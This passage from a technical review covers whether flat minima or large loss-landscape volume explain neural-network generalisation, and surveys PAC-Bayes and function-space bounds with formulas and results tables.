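Networks trained on mislabelled data are sharper and generalise worse, which fits the flatness and volume explanations equally well. Fan and colleagues' control with correctly labelled data distinguishes between these explanations, because networks trained on more data generalised better but lay in smaller regions of the small dataset's loss landscape. Fan and colleagues measured each region along 500 random directions, usually with the same cutoff of 0.1.

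The result held on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It did not depend on a few unusual directions, because random steps away from the small-data networks went further before reaching the cutoff than any of the steps away from the networks trained on all the data. Typical distances reflect average curvature, so the result is strong evidence that the better networks were sharper, but weaker evidence about their true volume.

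The flat minima hypothesis ranks these networks in the wrong order. Fan and colleagues' results mostly support the hypothesis if it is meant only for solutions that training finds on a given dataset. On MNIST, smaller batches led to larger regions and better accuracy, and SAM led to larger regions and slightly better accuracy. Among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the relation was noisy and varied with the task and the amount of data. But the usual reasons for preferring flat solutions, such as short descriptions and tolerance to shifts in the loss, do not depend on how the solution was found, so if flatness itself made networks generalise, it should do so for any network that fits the data.

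The conflict is with using flatness to rank solutions. It would not rule out a guarantee that flat solutions have a small generalisation gap, because such a guarantee would imply nothing about how well sharp solutions generalise.

Part of the difference in volume may come from the networks' confidence in their predictions. A network trained on only 60 images can reach a loss very close to zero on those images, while one trained on 60,000 has to balance its fit to them against its fit to the rest. The first network's loss then has further to rise before it reaches 0.1. Fan and colleagues found the same ordering with a cutoff of 0.01, but they did not match the networks' starting losses.

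The volume hypothesis fits these results better. If training favours large regions, it will miss the better solutions to a small dataset because they take up so little space. Adding data shrinks the regions around these solutions, but the regions around the small-data networks shrink faster or vanish, because those networks get the new examples wrong. At every dataset size in the image tasks, the network trained on exactly that dataset had the largest region.

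However, an optimiser produced all of these networks, so comparing them cannot show that training finds typical solutions. Pakman and colleagues counted solutions over the whole weight space of binary networks and found that random solutions to a 30-image training set were far less accurate than trained ones. The small-data networks and the better ones might both be unusual, and most of the low-loss volume might contain networks that generalise worse than either.

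### The power law and the scale of the weights

In the image experiments, the largest distance to the cutoff followed a power law in the number of training examples D:

r_max ∝ D^α.

The networks below are fully connected and trained with AdamW unless the table gives something else.

| Data and network | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy, all the data | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 67.5% | 97.7% | −0.18 |
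| MNIST, SGD | 68.1% | 97.9% | −0.14 |
| MNIST, AdamW with SAM | 67.8% | 97.8% | −0.15 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% | −0.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.9% | 88.2% | −0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.7% | 52.8% | −0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% | −0.23 |

For the first network, ten times as much data makes the region about 34% narrower. Because the network has roughly 235,000 weights, the region's volume shrinks by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. The law held across a thousandfold range of dataset sizes. On each dataset, the networks that generalised better had exponents closer to zero. Fan and colleagues suggest that a well-suited architecture makes the loss on a small dataset resemble the loss on a large one, so adding data changes the loss landscape less.

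The exponents depend heavily on the measurement method, not only on the task. On MNIST, lowering the cutoff to 0.01 changed α from −0.18 to −0.26, and removing the correction for the size of the weights changed it to −0.09. The trend held under both changes.

The correction for weight size matters because rescaling the weights can change the volume without changing the function. Fan and colleagues show that in a model with two weights, the region visible from (b, 1/b) has the same area for every b. This is because multiplying one weight by b and dividing the other by b preserves areas and straight lines. They were unsure whether the volume also stays the same in larger networks, and in general it does not. If one layer has N₁ weights and the next has N₂, multiplying the first layer's weights by b and dividing the second's by b multiplies the volume by b^(N₁−N₂). In a ReLU network the size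 of their MNIST model, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's would increase the raw volume by about 50,000 orders of magnitude, more than the effect of ten times the data. Fan and colleagues therefore scaled each random step to the size of the weights in the same layer or filter.

Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, used a more careful sampler on networks with about 2,500 weights. At each distance from a trained network, they started with a population of random directions, gradually increased the penalty on loss, and repeatedly copied and varied the directions with low loss. For a single-layer model whose volume they could calculate from theory, the estimates approached the predicted curve as the model grew. They then kept the number of training examples at 512 and changed only the labels. The more the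 labels of similar MNIST images disagreed, the faster the low-loss volume shrank close to the solution. In a simpler two-dimensional problem, the volume further out shrank at nearly the same rate however mixed the labels were. A region can therefore shrink because the data become harder to fit, even when the number of examples stays the same, and measuring a single radius or curvature would not show where it shrinks.

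### When many small regions outweigh a large one

Fan and colleagues found that the pattern on images did not always hold for the swiss roll, a problem with two classes of points arranged in a spiral, or for modular arithmetic with base 97. With enough training data on these tasks, training sometimes found a network in a *smaller* region than networks trained on even more data. In these cases the flatter solutions generalised better, as the flat minima hypothesis predicts, but training did not find them.

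Fan and colleagues reply that many small regions may together have more volume than the large one. This can easily happen in high dimensions. Suppose a network has to label 1,000 unseen inputs with two classes. Only one labelling has no mistakes, while about 6 × 10¹³⁹ have exactly 100 mistakes. If each labelling has one region, and the perfect labelling's region has 10¹⁰⁰ times the volume of any other, the regions with 100 mistakes still have about 6 × 10³⁹ times its volume combined. In a network with 4,400 weights, roughly the size of the swiss-roll model, increasing a region's radius by only about 5% makes its volume 10¹⁰⁰ times as large.

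This is a coherent defence, but Fan and colleagues did not count the regions, and without a count it could explain almost any result. Even if the trained network's region is not the largest, the volume hypothesis could still hold because there may be many more regions like it. The swiss-roll model is small enough for the Wang–Landau method to estimate the total volume at each test accuracy, which would settle the question for that task. The exceptions may also be partly noise. The volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes, and on the swiss roll the choice of cutoff could change which region looked larger.

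Modular arithmetic provides another counterexample to the flat minima hypothesis, this time without extra data. Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on about a third of the examples. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, its training loss barely changed, but its test accuracy rose greatly and its region shrank steadily. The region had started shrinking before test accuracy rose. They think the final network is algorithmically simple even though it is sharp, which would mean that flatness is a poor proxy for simplicity here. They argue that the result fits the volume hypothesis, because training finds the larger region first.

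That account appears to conflict with *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, which reports that typical solutions on such tasks generalise better than trained ones. Both could be right if the solutions that generalise lie in a great many small regions. Training would then move the network from a large region of poorly generalising solutions to one of these small regions, which together have more volume than the large one.

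## Generalisation bounds built on flatness

A generalisation bound is a theorem that guarantees a maximum error on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds use flatness directly, and turn the old description-length argument into such a guarantee.

### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a distribution over networks and not to a single one. A researcher first fixes a prior P over the weights, then collects n training examples, and may use them in any way to choose a second distribution Q. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the classification error, Haddouche (2025), in *An Introduction to PAC-Bayes Learning and Its Links to Flat Minima*, gives the standard version:

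L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √{[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n}.

L(Q) is the average true error of networks drawn from Q, and L̂(Q) is their average training error. KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q differs from the prior P. The bound holds for every Q at once, except with probability δ, the chance of drawing an unrepresentative training set. The logarithm is small, about 10 for 55,000 examples and δ = 0.025, so the ratio of the KL divergence to n matters most.

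The proof has two main steps. First, a network chosen before the data arrive is unlikely to have a large difference between training error and true error, so the prior P probably gives little weight to networks with large differences. Second, a general inequality shows that Q can give such networks more weight only by moving away from P, which raises the KL divergence. The first step fails if P depends on the training data.

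A tighter version replaces the square root with

kl(L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n,

where kl(p‖q) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. With no training errors, 55,000 examples and a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, the square-root version guarantees an error of at most 21% and the tighter version 8.7%.

### Width and distance

Flatness enters through the choice of Q. Let Q be a Gaussian cloud around the trained weights w, with standard deviation σᵢ for weight i, and let P be a Gaussian centred on w₀ with standard deviation τ for every weight. For a single weight x, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

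ln(τ/σ) − (x − w)²/2σ² + (x − w₀)²/2τ².

Averaged over the cloud, (x − w)² is σ² and (x − w₀)² is σ² + (w − w₀)². Adding up the weights gives

KL(Q‖P) = Σ [ln(τ/σᵢ) + σᵢ²/2τ² − ½] + ‖w − w₀‖²/2τ².

The sum is zero when the cloud is as wide as the prior, and grows as the cloud narrows. A weight with σ = τ/10 adds 1.8 nats, and each further halving of σ adds about ln 2 nats, or one bit, as in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's code. If a million weights needed σ = τ/10, the KL divergence would be 1.8 million nats, which would make the bound useless with 55,000 examples. But widening the cloud raises the average training loss by about ½ Σ hᵢσᵢ², where hᵢ is the curvature for weight i, so the cloud can be wide in a flat region without raising the loss much.

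A linear form of the bound, due to Catoni, shows the best compromise. For any t > 0 fixed in advance,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/t + t/8n.

If the loss is quadratic near w, the best widths satisfy 1/σᵢ² = 1/τ² + t hᵢ. Curvature and distance then add

(1/2t) Σ ln(1 + t hᵢτ²) + ‖w − w₀‖²/(2tτ²)

to the bound. Directions with curvature well below 1/(tτ²) add almost nothing, and a direction 100 times sharper than another adds at most 2.3/t more. Like the local entropy that Entropy-SGD maximises, the bound therefore depends on the logarithms of all the curvatures and not just on the largest.

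The last term does not depend on flatness, so two equally flat solutions can have very different guarantees. A solution 100τ from the centre of the prior adds 5,000 nats to the KL divergence, and one 1,000τ away adds 500,000. A wider prior reduces this term, but then the cloud also has to be wider.

### The first non-vacuous bounds

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first useful generalisation bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained fully connected networks with SGD on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then put a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights and adjusted its centre, its widths and the width of the prior over another 200,000 steps to lower the bound. At each step they drew one network from the distribution and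 followed the gradient of its loss plus a penalty based on the KL divergence.

They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which do not depend on the training data. This gave much better bounds than centring it on zero. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, and they reasoned that the starting weights already determine most such arrangements of the units. They picked the prior's width from a list fixed in advance, which loosens the bound only slightly.

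| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, SGD | Test error, noisy network | KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Two of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | Vacuous |

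The noisy network draws fresh weights from the cloud for each prediction. For the first network, the KL divergence of 5,144 nats is 0.011 nats per weight. Even if this came entirely from the cloud being narrower than the prior, the cloud would be only about 10% narrower in each direction. The noisy network's training error was still only 2.8%, so almost every direction is flat on the scale of the prior. The same architecture trained on random labels has a KL divergence 39 times as large, so the bound distinguishes learning from memorising.

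The bound explains much less about the differences between networks that learned. It is five to six times the noisy networks' test error, and it rises from 16.1% to 22.3% while that error hardly changes.

### When the prior follows the weights

A second paper connected these bounds to Entropy-SGD and its search for wide valleys. For a fixed prior, the Q that minimises Catoni's bound is the Gibbs posterior, which reweights the prior by exp(−tL̂). With this choice,

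L̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/t = −(1/t) ln ∫ exp(−tL̂(w′)) p(w′) dw′.

If the prior is a Gaussian centred on the current weights w, the integral matches the one in the definition of local entropy, up to constants. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, proved that the weights with the highest local entropy are exactly those that minimise a bound of this form. When Entropy-SGD updates w, it also moves the centre of the prior.

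The minimised value is not a valid guarantee, because the theorem requires a prior that does not depend on the training data. In the Gaussian formula, letting the prior follow the weights removes the distance term and leaves only flatness. In practice, Entropy-SGD with little noise in its inner loop, including the amount Chaudhari and colleagues had recommended for MNIST, fitted random labels, on which the true error is 50%.

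Dziugaite and Roy corrected the bound using differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the result. If changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, the prior can depend on the data, and the right-hand side of the tighter bound grows by about 2ε². They made Entropy-SGD private by adding noise to its outer loop, with ε ≈ 0.033, so the correction was about 0.002. On the two-class MNIST task, a convolutional network had an error bound of about 3% and a test error of about 2%, and it did not overfit random labels.

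They call these bounds optimistic because they assume that the noisy training has converged, which they could not check. The privacy also reduced accuracy, with test errors 5 to 10 times those of SGD.

### Bounds in 2025 and 2026

Later bounds with a prior that does not use the data are still loose. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, trained networks directly on tighter versions of the bound. Their best bound on ten-class MNIST guaranteed an error of at most 31.5%. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 90% error, their bounds were 73.8% for a convolutional network with 9,946 weights and 75.8% for one with 315,722. For larger networks the bound was vacuous, and training left Q at the prior.

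Tighter bounds exist, but many of them use part of the training set to choose the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues point out that on CIFAR-10 this becomes equivalent to an ordinary train-test split, because Q ends up almost identical to the prior and the remaining data in effect serve as a test set. Such a bound can be a useful certificate, but it provides little evidence that flatness explains the low error. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (November 2026) still described the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a test set.

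These bounds are loose partly because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, point out that rescaling can make the KL divergence from a fixed Gaussian prior arbitrarily large, as it can with curvature. They searched for the rescaling that gives the smallest KL divergence. This typically cut the divergence to a quarter and halved the bound, making some vacuous bounds informative. Ideally the bound would compare distributions over functions, but nobody knows how to compute the divergence between those distributions for real networks.

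García-Pérez and colleagues think it very unlikely that the current PAC-Bayes framework will explain why deep learning works so well. They argue that the KL divergence grows with the total number of weights, while a network uses far fewer effective dimensions. The small KL divergences on two-class MNIST show that this growth need not be proportional, but the results on CIFAR-10 support their general point.

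### From the noisy network to the deployed one

All these bounds apply to the noisy network, but people normally deploy the one at the centre of the cloud. In one of García-Pérez and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the noisy network had a test error of 16.3% and the central one 9.6%. The theorem does not guarantee that the central network will do better.

If the loss were convex in the weights, the loss at the centre could never exceed the average over the cloud. Neural networks do not have this property. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, therefore calculate exactly what the switch from the cloud to its centre w̄ costs. They add

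Ω = [L̂(Q) − L̂(w̄)] − [L(Q) − L(w̄)]

to the bound. The first bracket is how much the noise raises the training loss, and the second is how much it raises the true loss. The penalty is small if noise has about the same effect on both.

The second bracket is unknown, so they derive an upper limit on Ω for smooth losses and networks. For a cloud of width σ and weights of total length at most R, the main term is proportional to

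(Rσ/√n) √(β²J + ℓ²H),

where ℓ and β measure how steep and how curved the loss is as a function of the network's outputs. J and H measure how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights, through first and second derivatives respectively. Flat networks have small J and H, so flatness now helps twice, by allowing a wider cloud and by making the step to the central network cheaper. But the size of the weights also enters through R, and the bound still contains the original KL divergence. The guarantee applies to the right network without becoming tight.

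Earlier methods used the margin, the difference between the output for the correct class and the next highest output, to carry a guarantee from the cloud of noisy networks to the network at its centre. This works if the noise cannot change any output by more than a quarter of the required margin. Lemire Paquin and colleagues avoid this requirement and can use the same loss for training and for the bound. A third approach, disintegration, gives a guarantee for one network drawn at random from the cloud, with a small additional chance of a bad draw.

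*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds a deployed network's error without using any measure of its flatness. The method is to train a simpler network that has a good bound of its own, then use unlabelled data to bound how often the two networks disagree. The deployed network's error is at most the simpler network's error plus the rate of disagreement. The paper applies this to networks as large as GPT-2 and reports much stronger guarantees than other computable bounds give for unmodified networks. A good guarantee therefore need not depend on the deployed network's flatness.

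### Flat solutions that fail

Some theorems replace the KL divergence with a measure of flatness. Haddouche gives one for Gibbs posteriors, under technical assumptions on the prior and the loss. The bound is small if the training error is low and the gradients of the training loss and of the loss on new examples are both small on average over the posterior. So the loss on new examples has to be flat as well, and a flat training loss does not ensure this.

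In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) show that flat minima can generalise poorly without that condition. They study problems in which the loss on each example is smooth, non-negative and convex in the weights, and call a minimum ρ-flat if the loss is zero everywhere within distance ρ of it. Even under this strict definition, they construct a problem with a flat minimum whose expected loss on new data stays above a constant, while a sharp minimum of the same training loss generalises as well as possible.

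In a simplified example, a flat minimum generalises worse than a sharp one. Suppose there are 2²⁰ weights, about a million, and each example involves a random half of them. The loss on an example is the sum of max(0, wᵢ − 1)² over the weights it involves. With 20 training examples, there is a 63% chance that at least one weight is involved in none of them. Setting that weight to 3 and the rest to 0 gives a solution with zero training loss everywhere within distance 1 of it, but a loss of 4 on half of all new examples. Setting every weight to 1 gives zero loss on all possible examples, but this solution is sharp because a slight increase in almost any weight raises the training loss.

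A PAC-Bayes bound gives no guarantee for either solution. With a prior centred on zero and τ = 0.2, the bad solution's one large weight adds 112 nats to the KL divergence, far too many for 20 examples. The good solution is about 1,000 units from zero and would add 13 million nats, so ranking the two by KL divergence would pick the bad one.

Schliserman and colleagues also prove that seeking flat minima can harm generalisation. They analyse SAM and a more exact version that follows the gradient at the worst point within a radius r. The exact version reaches a flat minimum, but the solution can still generalise badly if r exceeds the flatness radius ρ by about 1/√T after T steps. SAM can fit the training data and end at a sharp minimum that generalises badly. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD generalise optimally in the same setting. These results use losses built to produce the worst case,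 so they do not predict that SAM will fail on photographs, where it usually helps. However, they rule out any general theorem that flatness is enough for good generalisation, even for convex problems.

### Where the flattest solutions generalise

A positive result therefore has to assume something about the data and the network. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, study two-layer networks without biases, trained on n examples with n-dimensional Gaussian inputs. The labels depend on only a few directions in the input, plus noise. The networks have at least n hidden units, so they can interpolate the data in ways that generalise well and in ways that generalise badly. Sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, which at an interpolating solution equals the average squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.

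Their first theorem answers part of Dinh and colleagues' objection. If the hidden units of a ReLU network point in the wrong directions, rescaling can make the network flatter but cannot reduce its sharpness below about √n times the minimum. The second theorem covers labels that are a sum of functions, each depending on one direction of the input. If the noise is low and the network can approximate these functions well, every interpolating solution within a constant factor of the minimum sharpness generalises, but the theorem does not cover solutions that are only moderately flat.

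Leaving out biases seems essential to Vardhan and colleagues' theorem, although they say that their results extend to networks with biases and that the known counterexamples depend on inputs made of zeros and ones or of plus and minus ones. A direct calculation suggests that the memorising network Wen and colleagues found, with one hidden unit per training example, also works for Gaussian inputs. The calculation uses 10,000 such inputs in 10,000 dimensions, with labels given by a single ReLU unit whose weights have length one. Each input has a length of about 100, but extends only about 1 in the direction of any other input, and almost never more than 7. If each hidden unit points towards its own training input and has a bias that blocks anything below 7, it outputs zero for the other training inputs and practically all new ones. With the best scaling, this network's sharpness is about 80,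 compared with 100 for the single unit that generalises perfectly.

### Sharpness together with complexity

The Gaussian formula contains both width and distance, which suggests that sharpness might predict generalisation better when combined with a measure of the network's size or complexity. Jiang and colleagues had found little benefit from combining the two in one formula. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided choosing a formula by looking at pairs of networks in which one was both flatter and less complex than the other. They counted how often that network still had the larger generalisation gap.

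They tested 16 combinations of measures. The table uses two measures of adaptive sharpness: "curvature", which is the trace of the rescaled Hessian, and "large noise", which is the average rise in loss when each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of half its size. Weight norm is the length of the weight vector, and function norm is the overall size of the network's outputs on a reference dataset. Lower percentages are better, and a measure unrelated to the gap would score about 50%.

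| Networks | Curvature, weight norm | Large noise, weight norm | Curvature, function norm | Large noise, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
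| Architectures and optimisers pooled | 64.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 6.6% |

Large noise usually works much better than curvature, which fits the PAC-Bayes argument, since the cloud in a useful bound has to be wide. The last row matters most for comparing optimisers. Curvature combined with weight norm does worse than chance there, while large noise combined with function norm is wrong for only 6.6% of the pairs of networks. The count leaves out every pair in which one network is flatter and the other less complex, so it does not show how to weigh flatness against complexity. A linear formula based on the best two measures in that row explains only about a third of the variation in the gap. Cheng and colleagues also found no combination that worked well for the WideResNet without batch normalisation.

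The function norm may predict the generalisation gap well for a simpler reason. The gap was measured as test loss minus training loss, not as a difference in accuracy. Doubling a network's outputs changes none of its predicted labels but roughly doubles the cross-entropy loss on confident mistakes, which are much more common on test data than on training data. The function norm also doubles, so it would predict a larger gap even though accuracy is unchanged. Repeating the analysis with the gap in accuracy would show how much of the result depends on confidence.

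## Generalisation bounds built on volume

Rescaling a network's layers can make a PAC-Bayes bound over its weights too loose to be useful, even though the network still computes the same function. Bounds over functions avoid this problem by using the volume P(f) of a single function, or the total volume P(S) of all functions that fit the training set. They guarantee a maximum error that researchers can compare with test results.

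### A bound for one function

A function with true error ε fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). A bad function is therefore unlikely to fit by luck, but a network can compute so many functions that some bad ones might. To control this, divide a small total risk δ among the functions in proportion to P(f), so that f gets a share of δP(f). Setting e^(−εm) equal to this share gives

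ε = [ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ] / m.

A function with a higher true error than this fits the training set with probability at most δP(f). These bounds sum to at most δ over all functions, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every function with zero training error has true error at most its own ε. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, trace the bound to a 1998 paper by David McAllester.

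If P(f) is 10⁻⁵⁰ and δ is 0.05, the numerator is 115 + 3 = 118. The bound on the error is then about 12% with 1,000 examples and 1.2% with 10,000.

The theorem holds for any P fixed before the data arrive, so choosing P means deciding in advance which functions to favour. On the seven-bit problem, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 12% if the network fits 64 random examples with that function. If all 2¹²⁸ functions had equal probability, the bound would be 143%, which is vacuous.

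For images, P(f) is too small to be useful. The function f specifies a label for every possible image, so two networks that label even one image differently count as different functions and split the volume between them. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that the bound does not account for how similar two functions are.

### Adding up the functions that fit

The solution is to replace P(f) with P(S). Guess and check shows why this works. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, imagine drawing the whole sequence of random networks before anyone collects the training data. When the data arrive, guess and check picks the first network in the sequence that fits. It tries about 1/P(S) networks on average, so it is in effect choosing from a list of that length. The chance that a bad network on the list fits by luck is at most about e^(−εm)/P(S),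 and setting this to δ gives

ε ≈ [ln 1/P(S) + ln 1/δ] / m.

The number of tries depends on the training set, so a proof needs some extra terms. The version that Valle-Pérez and Louis prove is

−ln(1 − ε) < [ln 1/P(S) + ln m + ln 1/δ + ln 1/γ] / (m − 1),

where γ is the chance of drawing an unusually bad network from those that fit. It applies to a single random network, whereas the earlier version by Valle Pérez and colleagues bounds the average error of all the random networks that fit.

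Suppose 10²⁰ functions fit 1,000 examples and each has probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Then P(S) is 10⁻³⁰, and with δ = γ = 0.05 the guarantee improves from 12% to 8%.

### Why the bound follows learning curves

P(S) can be built up one example at a time. Let pᵢ be the probability that a random network gets example i right, given that it fits all the earlier ones. Then P(S) = p₁p₂…p_m, and

ln 1/P(S) = Σ ln 1/pᵢ.

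When pᵢ is close to 1, ln 1/pᵢ is about 1 − pᵢ, which is the chance of getting example i wrong before seeing its label. Dividing the sum by m gives roughly the average error of guess and check over all the smaller training sets. The bound therefore follows the learning curve, but lags behind it because it includes the errors made with very little data.

In many experiments, error falls with the number of training examples m as bm^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1. The average error over smaller training sets is then about bm^(−α)/(1 − α), so the bound falls with the same exponent as the error. If α is ½, the bound is about twice the true error. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove this for large training sets, with a larger constant if the chance of error varies a lot between examples.

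They tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments, with 19 architectures and five image datasets. They trained the networks to zero training error with Adam and estimated P(S) with a Gaussian process. The bound correctly reflected differences between datasets, amounts of training data and architectures, including the effect of changing how a convolutional network pools its signals. They could also use the bound to estimate the exponents of learning curves, but it did not capture the effect of network width.

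Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier compared the bound with the errors of networks trained on 10,000 images in two classes.

| Data | Convolutional, error | Convolutional, bound | Fully connected, error | Fully connected, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds are 1.5 to 6 times the errors, but they are higher for datasets with higher errors. A bound of 13.4% implies a P(S) of around 10⁻⁶²⁰. Coin tosses would label all 10,000 images correctly with probability 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, which corresponds to a bound of 50%.

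For the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the bound is above 50%. By this estimate, random networks are less likely than coin tosses to produce the correct training labels, although the trained network classifies 66% of new images correctly. This is possible because confident mistakes can make P(S) very small even when most predictions are right. An example with pᵢ = 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, while an even guess adds 0.7.

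### When a small network could produce the labels

These estimates show that P(S) is large on real data, but they don't explain why. Buzaglo and colleagues propose that it is large because a much smaller network, called the teacher, could produce the same labels. They study networks whose weights each take one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. A wide network computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's units and ignore the rest. The weights going into the ignored units can then take any values, so a great many settings of the weights give the same function.

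Suppose a network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, and the teacher has 10 hidden units. The ten hidden units that copy the teacher's need the right values for their 1,010 weights and biases, and the output unit needs the right values for its 1,001. The other 99,990 weights and biases can take any value. The probability of drawing the teacher's function is therefore at least Q⁻²⁰¹¹, and with Q = 4, about 28,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10% with 95% probability. If all 102,001 weights and biases had to be right, the same argument would require 1.4 million examples. Doubling the width to 2,000 hidden units raises the 28,000 by about half.

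The theorem is less convincing for large image datasets. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher must be to explain the test errors of standard networks on ImageNet. The teacher could have about 241,000 weights for ResNet-18, which has an error of 30%, and about 159,000 for ResNet-50, which has an error of 25%. It would also have to label every image correctly, which no known network of any size does. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check whether such a teacher exists. Their theorem also has a version for imperfect teachers, but the number of examples it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

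### Random solutions with no error at all

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove that weights drawn at random from those that fit the training data can generalise perfectly after a finite number of examples. They study regression with labels from a noiseless teacher. Each training example is an equation that the weights must satisfy. It typically removes one dimension from the set of wrong solutions, but it never removes weights that compute the teacher's function. With enough examples, the wrong solutions have fewer dimensions than the right ones, so the probability of drawing a wrong solution is zero.

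Take a network that computes abx + c, and a teacher that returns x. The right solutions form a curve in three dimensions, where ab = 1 and c = 0. One training example leaves a whole surface of solutions, and a random point on it is almost certainly not on the curve. A second example leaves only the curve. The theorem guarantees zero error once the number of examples reaches

(number of weights) − (dimension of the set of right solutions) + 1,

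which is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 here, one more than necessary.

For the 1,000-unit network in the previous example, the theorem guarantees zero error after 2,012 examples, provided the units use a smooth function such as tanh. This is far fewer than 28,000 because an exact number carries much more information than a class label.

For linear networks, Yoshida and colleagues show that one more example than the teacher has weights is enough, however large the trained network is. But any method that fits the examples exactly would normally find the right function with fewer. A linear function of ten inputs, for example, has 11 unknown numbers, so 11 examples normally determine it. The teacher has at least 11 weights and biases, so the theorem's threshold is at least 12.

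Real training also stops before the loss reaches zero. Near the set of perfect fits, wrong solutions have a small but non-zero volume, and the theorem does not give the constant that determines how small that volume is. Yoshida and colleagues report that LeNet's test losses on MNIST were consistent with their threshold, but they mostly used Adam to find the solutions because guess and check was too slow. A gradient-free search gave similar results.

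### When random sampling is provably worse

The theorems so far show that random sampling can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as training. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that it sometimes generalises worse. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix, whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns, from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. The network represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices.

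As the weight matrices get wider, the entries of a random product become independent. The measurements then contain no information about the rest of the matrix, so guess and check does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. In the simplest case, with two linear layers and suitable measurements, gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the matrix, so random sampling is worse than gradient descent here.

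Depth has the opposite effect to width. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is nearly rank one. If the target also has rank one, the probability that guess and check fails falls at least as fast as one over the depth. In experiments that recovered a 5 × 5 matrix from 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent with linear and tanh units did well at every width and depth tested.

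This does not contradict the zero-error theorem, because 15 measurements cannot determine 25 unknown entries. The width result also does not carry over directly to images, because the matrix task is equivalent to giving a network inputs that have nothing in common. The theorem covers only odd activation functions such as tanh, for which a very wide random network gives independent outputs on such inputs. Images overlap, so a random network's outputs on them are correlated, which lets a Gaussian process generalise. The depth result relies on a target that suits the bias of deep products. Both results therefore depend on how well the bias of random networks matches the task.

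### Allowing some training error

Guess and check accepts only perfect fits, but noisy training is closer to sampling from the Gibbs posterior. This distribution reweights the prior by exp(−βL̂), where L̂ is the training loss and β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the training data have no influence, and as β grows the networks with the lowest loss dominate. Older bounds for the Gibbs posterior were roughly β/m, where m is the number of training examples, so they became useless once β exceeded m, which is also when the networks start to fit the data closely.

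Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, proves a bound that can still be useful there. Let V(s) be the probability that random weights have a training loss of at most s. For a network h drawn from the Gibbs posterior, and a loss between 0 and 1,

kl(L̂(h) ‖ L(h)) ≤ [βr + ln 1/V(L̂(h) + r) + ln(2√m/δ)] / m,

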